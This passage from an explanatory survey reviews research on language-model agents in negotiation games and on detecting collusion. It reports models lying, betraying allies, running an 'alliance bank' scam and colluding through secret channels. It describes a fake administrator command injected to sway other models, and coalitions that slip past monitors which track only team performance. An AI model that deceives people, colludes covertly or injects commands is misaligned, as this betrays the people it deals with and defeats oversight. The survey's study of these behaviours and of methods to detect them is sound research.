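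Across 162 starting positions, an ordinary agent won 22.2% of games, while one that could not negotiate won 12.3%. The other three players could still make deals, so it may have lost partly because they cooperated against it, as in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments. Agents told to deal with only one partner won 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. They kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% for ordinary agents.

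### How the others see a growing power

Duffy and colleagues' relationship ratings can help show whether opponents recognise a leader. According to the main text, feelings towards a player usually worsen as its army grows, but the graph cited as evidence shows how the growing power rates the other players. Their opinions of the growing power remain more neutral, according to another graph's caption. Claude Opus 4 was the exception and did not become more hostile as it gained centres.

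The clearest result is that a growing power starts to treat everyone else as an enemy. This might help it prepare an attack, and opponents who still see it as neutral may be slow to unite against it. The ratings alone cannot show whether they do.

Among the strongest models, o3 stood out because its opponents still rated it favourably when its army was large. The researchers compared it with other models that had armies of the same size, so its popularity was not simply a result of having a small army. But every opponent was Devstral-Small, and stronger models might have rated it less favourably.

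Duffy and colleagues tested whether a player could talk its way out of a coalition against it. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and gave Turkey one negotiation phase to improve its relationships using a method they had chosen. They tried each method 20 times with each of several models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small always played the other powers. They counted a success when another power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

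Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Turkey could also insert a fake command, presented as coming from an administrator, that told the recipient to obey. This succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, and caused by far the largest shifts in the ratings. The fake command exploits a weakness in how a language model handles instructions, so its success is not evidence of skilled diplomacy. The test also ended after the talks, so it did not measure whether players would call off an attack.

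The paper describes the experiment inconsistently. The persuader is Turkey in the main text but France in the appendix. The paper gives the total number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and its table of scores contains 12. These discrepancies don't overturn the results, but anyone repeating the study should check the code to see what the researchers ran.

A coalition did stop the leader in one game between strong models, according to HK01's *AI玩桌遊大激鬥 15回合揭真面目*, a news report on 15 early games in the Diplomacy project. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when o3 organised a secret coalition against it. Claude Opus 4 joined after o3 offered a four-way draw. Soon after the coalition stopped Gemini, o3 betrayed and eliminated Claude. Language models can therefore form such a coalition, but one game is not enough to estimate how often they do.

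### The So Long Sucker experiment

So Long Sucker tests betrayal more directly than this Diplomacy benchmark because only one player can win and survival earns nothing. In a January 2026 forum post, one experimenter reported 162 games between language models. Most games were between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The winner depended strongly on how many chips each player started with.

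| Starting chips | Average length | Gemini 3 Flash wins | GPT-OSS 120B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 17 turns | 9% | 67% |
| 7 | about 54 turns | 90% | 10% |

The author concludes that short games underestimate a model's ability to deceive. Longer games give a player more time to build trust and exploit it, but they also require players to remember more deals and track more chips, so Gemini may have won partly by making fewer mistakes. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give every model an accurate summary of the position and past promises before each turn, then see whether Gemini still wins 90% of the longer games.

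In the four-model games, Gemini often proposed an "alliance bank", offering to hold other players' chips and return them later. It then closed the bank and kept the chips. Players who accepted risked running out of chips and being eliminated before Gemini returned any.

The game also let models write private thoughts, and in 107 cases these contradicted a public statement. In one, a model planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win by working together. This is good evidence of a planned lie. But GPT-OSS never used the private-thought tool in 146 games, so counting only written contradictions would make it look honest. The author suggests that it was making plausible promises without regard to the truth, although the absence of notes cannot establish this.

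Sixteen more games used four copies of Gemini. The copies no longer proposed the alliance bank, and referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. Each won about a quarter of the games, as identical players would on average whether or not they betrayed one another. The change in proposals is more informative than the win rates. It may mean that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate, as the author argues, or that it found no partner willing to hand over chips.

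The opponents in the four-model games were weak. A reader who played against the models commented that Kimi kept misstating who held which chips and claimed that players still in the game had been eliminated. The author's count of manipulative phrases includes 36 uses of "You're hallucinating", but some of those accusations may have been true if Gemini was replying to a player who had misread the board.

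All the counts come from one author, who does not report an independent check of how the messages were classified. The change in win rates is large enough to justify repeating the experiment, but the claim that deception caused it needs stronger evidence. A repeat should include stronger opponents, rotate the turn order, and test several game lengths. It should also compare games with and without messages to show how much of Gemini's advantage depends on talking.

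### Results with newer models

The Risk-like game tests some of the same ideas with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with an average of 20.2% across all six models, but it also kept more of its agreements (77.7% against 70.2%). Broken promises are therefore a poor measure of deception, because a player can deceive without breaking a promise, for example by hiding that it needs a region its ally also wants.

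O'Neill and colleagues then prompted agents to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations with deceptive messages rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements the agents kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Prompting agents to bargain harder or to seek more troops from other players also raised the win rate, to 30.9% in each case.

The researchers identified deception from the reasons agents wrote before acting, so this measure could have the same problem as the private thoughts in So Long Sucker. The wording of the game may also have influenced the agents, because their tool for starting a private conversation was called "Collude", even though the rules allowed private deals. Repeating the games with a neutral name for the tool would show whether the wording mattered.

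The 2026 experiments support the earlier findings that negotiation is valuable and that a model needs to be tested in more than one setting. Shi and colleagues also found that when different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not, which produced differences in payoff that lasted all ten rounds. Their games did not have a single winner, but O'Neill and colleagues' game did. The newest model in that game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, dates from March 2026. Neither experiment tested whether a model becomes more hostile as it gains power or whether longer games favour the better deceiver, so the findings on both questions still come from older models.

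Later in 2026, Patel reported in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* that AI models could carry out secret schemes together in Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a hidden evil team tries to eliminate a good team. The evil players know their teammates from the start and win or lose with them. They have to coordinate their lies, but they never have to choose an ally or decide when to betray one.

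## Testing whether agents are colluding

Two agents that keep helping each other may have a secret agreement, or their ordinary styles of play may happen to suit each other. An investigator can work towards an answer in four steps:

1. State what the rules and the operators allow. Coordination that they allow is an alliance.
2. Estimate what the suspects would do if each played independently.
3. Measure how much each suspect's actions benefit the other, and who pays for it.
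4. Rule out innocent causes, such as shared habits or a common reaction to public events.

### A suspicious run in Odd One Out

Suppose the rules of Odd One Out forbid agreements, and two players choose opposite actions ten rounds in a row. If everyone were tossing fair coins, the chance of a given pair doing this would be 1 in 1,024. With three pairs at the table, the chance that some pair does it is about 0.3%. The pattern also benefits the pair, because one of them is always the odd one out, so together they take the whole prize every round instead of the expected two thirds.

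This is strong evidence against independent coin tosses, but the players may have other independent habits, such as one suspect always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. The investigator can check by seating each suspect separately with new opponents. A habit should continue, while a player with an agreement has no reason to keep to it without the partner.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, propose a general test based on mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's:

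*I* = sum over all *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the first player does *x* while the second does *y*, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each player takes that action overall. Two players who toss separate coins score 0. Two allies who use a shared coin to choose opposite actions score 1 bit, the maximum with two actions. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure can detect varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors and also works in poker.

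Mutual information between two players' actions can miss collusion or suggest it where there is none. If two colluders agree before the game that one will always play 0 and the other always 1, their mutual information is zero, because neither action ever varies. To detect this collusion, the investigator needs to measure who benefits. Two honest players who both react to the last round's result can have mutual information well above zero. The investigator can correct for this by comparing only rounds that followed the same public events.

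### Who helps whom in poker

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, measure this benefit directly, without listing suspicious moves in advance. They look for partners who combine individually legal actions, such as a player who raises after every raise by a partner, whatever cards the player holds. (They call it cheating when partners show each other their cards, but think their method might detect that too.)

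The method starts by estimating what each player can expect to win from any position, assuming that every player follows the same fixed strategy for the rest of the hand. When a player acts, the method attributes the resulting changes in everyone's expected winnings to that player. It attributes changes caused by the cards to chance. The results for one hand go into a collusion table, where each column lists the effects of one player's actions.

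| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals require +1. Each player's effects must also add up to zero, because the game is zero-sum.)

C won this hand because of good cards, so the winnings alone would give no reason to suspect A and B. But A and B's actions helped each other and hurt C. The total impact score adds up the four effects that A and B had on themselves and each other, −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12, which is also the amount their actions cost C.

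The marginal impact score compares each suspect's effect on its partner with its effect on everyone else. A's effect was +8 on B and −5 on C, a difference of 13. B's effect was +13 on A and −7 on C, a difference of 20. These add up to a score of 33 for A and B, compared with −14 for A and C and −19 for B and C.

A single hand is weak evidence of collusion, so the researchers averaged the scores over many hands. They built 14 programs to play a shortened form of Texas hold'em, with a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two types were partners that gave each other's winnings 90% of the weight of their own. Two others were "accidental colluders": one always played as if the player on its right were a partner, and the other did the same for the player on its left. Every possible trio played a million hands. The table shows the four pairs that stood out, with scores in thousandths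 of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand.

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partners | 100.6 | 109.2 |
| Weak partners | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Strong and weak programs that help the player on their right | 37.5 | 119.6 |
| Strong programs that help the player on their right and left | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| Highest score of any other pair | 9.2 | 5.4 |

The method detected the weak partners even though they lost money overall. But it could not distinguish them from accidental colluders, because the 95% margin of error was about 15 either way. An investigator could separate the two by changing the seats, since an accidental colluder helps whoever sits on its right and a real partner keeps helping the same player.

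The results were similar when the researchers estimated winnings with a different strategy, and when they used only 100,000 hands per trio. They point out that professional online players often play over 400,000 hands a year. But each pair appeared in 12 trios, so even the smaller test used 1.2 million hands per pair. Two people who only sometimes share a table would take years to produce that much data.

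Mazrooei and colleagues recommend their scores for deciding whom to investigate, not as proof of collusion. One reason for caution is the number of pairs, since even fourteen players form 91. If two pairs are colluding and a test wrongly flags 5% of the other 89, it will flag four or five innocent pairs on average. Most of its accusations will then be wrong, even if it catches both guilty pairs. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5%, the investigator would need to lower the false-positive rate for each pair to about 0.05/91, or one in 1,800.

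### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) provides a large set of games in which language models choose their own allies. Seven models play under random names. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private conversation, makes a public speech, and then votes in secret to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players form a jury that chooses the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays others to survive may lose their jury votes.

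The results cover 999 games and 49 models, and no game included the same model twice. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the one in seven (14%) expected by chance. GPT-5.2, which ranked second, won 31%. Murphy rates the models so that each one's chance of winning is its rating divided by the sum of all seven players' ratings. GPT-5.5's rating is 5.64, so against six opponents rated 1 it would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of games.

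A high win rate is not evidence of collusion, because a player may win by being more persuasive. Private pacts are not evidence of it either, since the rules provide for private conversations. In a sample game, a player warned the others that two opponents had used almost identical phrases in their speeches, and took this as a sign of a secret voting bloc. One of the two had openly said in its speech that they had agreed on what to treat as a warning sign. The two and a third player then voted out the accuser, and the two reached the final together. The accuser was right that they were coordinating, but this was an alliance rather than collusion.

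Murphy also tested for favouritism between models from the same company, which the game was not designed to reward. For games whose two finalists came from different companies, the analysis compares how often jurors voted for a finalist from their own company with how often other jurors voted for finalists from that company. This prevents general popularity from being mistaken for favouritism. The calculation also allows for votes in the same game being related.

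| Finalist's company | Extra support from the same company's models, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 8.3 | below 0.001 |
| OpenAI | 15.7 | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 0.178 |

The 95% confidence interval for all companies runs from 4.7 to 11.8 points. Among the companies estimated separately, only OpenAI has a statistically significant effect, but the others' effects may also be real. Google's p-value implies an interval from about −3 to 24 points, which is consistent with either no favouritism or more favouritism than OpenAI's.

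These differences in jurors' votes have a smaller effect on who wins. Suppose one of five jurors comes from the same company as a finalist, and the other four are equally likely to choose either finalist. That juror decides the result only when the others split two to two, which happens 3/8 of the time. An extra 8.3 points of support from that juror then raises the finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points, and an extra 15.7 points raises it by about 6. A general preference for OpenAI models also can't explain why GPT-5.5 won more often than GPT-5.2, since both would benefit from it.

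The voting pattern shows a preference, but it is not enough to show an agreement. The players had random names, so jurors did not know which company had made each finalist. They may have preferred speeches that resembled their own writing, or they may have learned similar standards for a good argument during training. Neither explanation requires a model to recognise another model from the same company or make a deal with it. Jurors are also kingmakers, who help choose the winner but have nothing to gain from the final vote.

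Murphy has published the game logs, including the private conversations, so researchers could search them for an agreement. If jurors from one company are coordinating, they should vote alike more often than their separate preferences would lead them to. If finalists are winning jurors over through earlier deals, the extra support should come mainly from jurors who talked to them privately. Researchers could also replay the final vote with both speeches rewritten in the same style. If the preference then disappeared, style would be the likely cause.

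### What agents are told about one another

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) separated an agent's real identity from the identity that others see. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), played two games. All agents shared the same goal, and none gained anything by supporting its own family. In one game, the agents had to give a single candidate at least three quarters of their votes. In the other, they had to agree on whom to remove until only a small group remained.

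The researchers ran each arrangement 50 times without labels, with each agent's true family shown, and with the family names shuffled so that every label was false. They recorded whom each agent contacted and whether the recipient then voted the same way, and used these links to sort the agents into groups. The table shows how closely the groups matched the families, from 0 (what chance would produce) to 1 (a perfect match).

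| Labels shown to the agents | Families compared with the groups | Match |
|---|---|---|
| None | Real families | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | Real families | 0.24–0.76 |
| Shuffled | Families on the labels | 0.18–0.69 |
| Shuffled | Real families | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents grouped themselves by label, even when the labels were false. When labels were shuffled, the two closest matches between these groups and the real families came from small teams in which one whole family had to receive the same false name, so the real and false groups overlapped. Agents also divided by meaningless colour names such as "teal" and "coral", so the names' reputations cannot be the whole explanation.

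A test for collusion has to measure who benefits as well as who acts together, because the votes alone might make these groups look like colluding factions. The agents had no separate prize to win, and the division hurt everyone. Groups with true labels succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 96% for groups without labels, and used 55% more text to reach a decision.

Without labels, the agents formed no family groups, but Agent Island's jurors preferred models from their own company despite the random names. These results are compatible because the experiments used different models and measured different things. A small preference can affect thousands of votes without dividing a team into separate groups. Agent Island's jurors also judged long speeches, so style had more chance to influence their votes. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models treated messages from their own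 family as slightly more predictable, whatever the labels said, but that this difference could not explain the groups.

Shuffling labels is a useful control in other games too. If cooperation follows the labels, the agents are reacting to what they have been told. If it follows the real models, the cause may be their style or training. If it follows neither and appears only between particular agents that have talked, an agreement is more likely. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding model names from the agents but not from the operator, who could then also run these checks later.

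### Comparing talk with action

When a whole team is supposed to pursue one goal, researchers can calculate its loss, which is the difference between the best score the team could have reached together and the score it got. If a team could score 100 and scores 90, its loss is 10. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to test for collusion among agents that assign software tasks, schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospitals.

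A loss may come from honest mistakes, so the researchers also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. They subtract the suspects' average for this amount from the other agents' average. If each suspect could have earned 1 more point and each of the others 4 more, the suspects have an advantage of 3.

The second measure is necessary because a coalition can benefit without visibly harming the team. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to favour their own coalition. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage, but the team's total loss stayed as low as in ordinary runs, so a monitor that tracked only total performance would have missed these coalitions.

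In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested 19 models in ten situations each, with and without the channel. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of collusive talk (0 to 5) | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
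| The pair's advantage over the others | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The channel increased talk that the judge labelled collusive, but had no detectable effect on the pair's advantage. The paper says most models tend to collude when they have such a channel, and part of its evidence is that the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would still rise in at least 11 models about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

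GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The researchers tested it in 50 situations and found that the channel increased the pair's advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first round, so the result is more likely to be due to chance. A fairer test would use only new situations or test every model in 50 situations.

Some of the supposedly collusive talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it wants, suggests another for the partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the pair also had more opportunity to communicate than the other agents. A better control would give the pair an extra channel of the same size, but let everyone read it. If the pair did just as well with that channel, secrecy would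 not explain their performance.

The judge was also imperfect. On 36 transcripts, its rankings matched those of three human raters fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (a correlation of 0.67), but less well on tampering with others' decisions (0.37) and attempts to deceive and manipulate others (0.42).

Agents that talk about colluding may fail to do it. Colluding Kimi-K2 agents, for example, gained little even when they moved first, because they overlooked better actions. Agents may also coordinate without writing anything a reader would recognise as suspicious, so innocent-looking messages do not rule out collusion.

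### Offering agents a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) lets agents decide whether to have a private channel. Experiments that assign one to two agents show only how they use it. The main game is Liar's Bar, in which four players take turns putting down cards and claiming that they all match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. Two partners who never challenge each other can therefore bluff more safely than the other players.

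The researchers offered each model either a secret channel for talking to a partner or secret strategic hints for both of them. They told the model that the tool was unfair to the other players and that it could refuse the offer. A model that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

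These refusals depended on the wording. The table shows how often the two models accepted the private tool when it was described neutrally, and how often they accepted fair tools available to everyone.

| Model | Channel called unfair | Channel described neutrally | Hints called unfair | Hints described neutrally | Fair tools for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
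| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-72B distinguished between fair and unfair tools when the offer pointed out the unfairness. Claude refused both, so its refusal of the unfair tools may not have come from a concern for fairness alone. Neither model simply accepted anything described neutrally, since both accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time under similar wording. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same dependence on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

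Other changes to the offer help explain the high acceptance rates. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models accepted or refused as before. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time, while three of the four small ones still accepted more than half the time.

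The original offer also came from the game's designer, which could suggest that the rules allowed the channel and that partners who used it would be allies, not colluders. When the researchers made an offer that did not mention the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to 0%, but the other eight models that had accepted the original offer still accepted at least 96% of the time. A stronger test would state clearly that the rules prohibit secret partnerships.

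Agents willing to collude did not always form a partnership. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers activated the hint tool. Investigators should therefore report separately how often agents accept, how often partnerships form and what the partners do.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied the last of these with four small open-weight models in series of 50 games, introducing the tools at game 20. With the secret channel, partners challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without it. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and about 80% included information about their cards.

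The channel provides better evidence of collusion than the hints, because the hints told partners not to challenge each other, while agents using the channel had to propose this themselves. Their messages record an agreement, and they changed their actions as agreed and benefited from it. Agent Island's jury votes show neither an agreement nor a benefit to the voter. But the models that played these games were much weaker than the newest models that received the offers, so the results do not show how well stronger partners would collude.

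## Playing with humans and AI agents at the same table

When humans and AI agents play together, an alliance can join two humans, two agents, or one of each. If any two of three players can take the prize, no pair has a payoff advantage, so the players' beliefs about who is human may decide which pair forms. An agent can also be a poor ally because it expects its partners to cooperate in ways that humans do not.

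### Conventions learned in self-play

Suppose two Diplomacy players who cannot talk both want to attack the same province. One must attack and the other support. The plan works if the northern player always attacks and the southern player always supports, or the other way round. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a player who switches alone spoils the attack. An agent that trains against copies of itself will settle on one of them, but nothing in its training makes this the one humans use. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.

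Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested an agent called DORA that learned entirely from self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. In the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%. If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players. A power with 10 centres against rivals with 8, 6, 5 and 5 gets 100/250, or 40%.

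| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, did far worse against six copies of DORA than DORA did against six copies of SearchBot, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The clearest evidence of clashing conventions comes from the two DORA runs, which used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Each still did badly against copies of the other.

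### Keeping an agent close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus to pursue a high score without drifting too far from human habits. The researchers first built a policy *τ* that imitates human games. In self-play, each player then maximises

expected score − *λ* × (distance between its own policy and *τ*)

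The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as a player chooses actions that humans rarely choose. Once the calculation settles, the player chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score. Suppose humans choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the unusual move's expected score is 0.02 higher. With *λ* = 0.1, the player chooses the unusual move 12% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01 this rises to 45%, and with *λ* = 0.001 the player almost always chooses it.

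Diplodocus models the other players using a range of *λ* values, but uses a very small *λ* for its own moves after the first turn. It can therefore predict roughly human play from its opponents without having to play that way itself.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six humans. BRBot, another agent in the test, had learned the best response to an imitation of human play.

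| Agent (50 games each) | Average score, with standard error | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over BRBot could easily be. The researchers caution that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus better than the best humans. DORA still scored close to an equal share, so even with its unfamiliar conventions it was an average player among humans.

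Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

That willingness can leave a player open to attack. In *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets, which he read as a friendly sign, and repeatedly supported his units in place, which served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these moves as an offer of alliance and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. A human can therefore act as an ally to an agent that has sent no messages, whether or not anything in the agent's calculations corresponds to an offer. This is one player's recollection, and Zijlstra is not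 an independent witness because he helped develop Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages.

### How Cicero ties messages to plans

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described how Cicero works. The program produces a message in five steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board and from its own conversations, using the same balance between score and human habit as Diplodocus.
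2. It chooses its own orders as the best response to those predictions.
3. It combines these orders with the orders it wants the recipient to give, considering only those the recipient is fairly likely to choose. The researchers call this combination an intent.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters reject candidates that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

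To train the language model, the researchers labelled each message from human games with the orders the two players would probably have given if the conversation had ended there. Experts then judged unfiltered messages that the model wrote in 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the position.

Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise that matched its plan early in a turn may not match it by the end. Cicero also considers only how a conversation affects the current turn's orders, so it does not weigh the damage that a betrayal could do to a long alliance.

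Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

The opponents' average follows from Cicero's own score, since the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Diplodocus did about as well without sending any messages, although it played different people in a different form of the game. Cicero's league score therefore does not measure how much its conversation contributed.

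### Strategy or persuasion?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of Cicero's talk from that of its tactics. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. In each game, those three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies using the best form of talk gained 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Talk may matter more with humans, because Cicero predicts their plans less well than those of its own copies.

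The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four humans each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every player had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Its advantage depended on the country it played. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for humans, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

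To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the orders each player planned before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then ordered it. They also used a program to find commitments in the messages and compare them with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts to persuade that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
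|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Humans were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other humans. This and Cicero's wins support the researchers' conclusion that Cicero relied more on strategy than on persuasion. But the measure may understate Cicero's influence, because Cicero asks for moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make, and a move the recipient had planned cannot count as persuasion. The result also comes from a small language model from 2022, so it does not show how persuasive newer models would be.

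The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. They also miss a kind of deceit that Zijlstra describes. When Cicero planned to attack a partner, its language model produced honest messages about the plan, but the filters rejected them because they would hurt Cicero, so the partner heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the partner's message in time, and the partner often accepted this and kept cooperating. An intent covers only orders, so a false excuse about the past does not contradict it. Zijlstra does not say how often this happened.

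### Do humans unite against bots?

Knudsen suggests that human players may gang up on programs, and quotes a paper on the Risk program MARS, which says that many humans in tournaments open to bots agree to "terminate the bots first". *On using Multi-agent Systems in Playing Board Games* (Johansson, 2006), by one of the two developers of MARS, describes the same strategy among players of Lux, a computer version of Risk. Johansson gives it as one reason for testing programs only against each other, but includes no counts or game records. Knudsen's own 75 games had only human players, so neither paper tests the claim, which is a developer's observation about one community.

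Humans could develop a custom of siding with each other even if they have nothing against machines, because visible labels make it easy for two humans to choose each other as partners. Two agents could use the same labels to unite against a human.

To test whether humans do this, researchers would have to tell them which players are agents. In the Diplomacy studies, they told players less than that. By contrast, webDiplomacy, a site for online play, held a Terminator Tournament in which each human played only against bots and knew it.

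| Test | Agents per game | What the human players knew |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus tournament | 1 of 7 | One opponent was an agent, but not which |
| Cicero's league games | 1 of 7 | The site had taken part in AI research, but not that this game included an agent |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | 3 to 5 of 7 | Some opponents were agents, but not which |
| Terminator Tournament | All opponents | Every opponent was an agent |

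These four tests cannot show whether humans unite against a known agent, because in the first three humans could not be sure whom to exclude, and in the last they had no other human to ally with. Other researchers may have tested this.

Humans in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, per message, as they lied to one another. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%), and 45 of their messages to other humans (about 2.0%). The researchers instead divide both counts by all the messages humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. That sixfold gap overstates the difference because humans sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent one another.

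Humans also marked more of Cicero's messages as lies (14.4%) than of each other's (7.1%). They were poor judges of each other's honesty. Of the 162 human messages they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies, and a random selection of 162 human messages would have included about three.

Players may have lied more to Cicero because they were prejudiced against bots. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. Cicero was also usually the stronger player, and players have good reason to deceive a leader, human or AI. A fair comparison would measure how often players lie to humans and agents in equally strong positions.

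It is also unclear how well the players could tell Cicero from humans. They guessed each opponent's identity throughout the game, and their average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The F-score combines the share of a player's Cicero guesses that were correct with the share of Ciceros the player found. In a game with three humans, each human faces four Ciceros and two other humans. A player who guessed that all six were Cicero would be right 67% of the time and find every Cicero, for an F-score of 0.80. The final average is therefore weak evidence that players could tell them apart. Returning players scored higher than first-timers, which is better evidence that people learned to recognise Cicero.

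### Do agents favour other agents?

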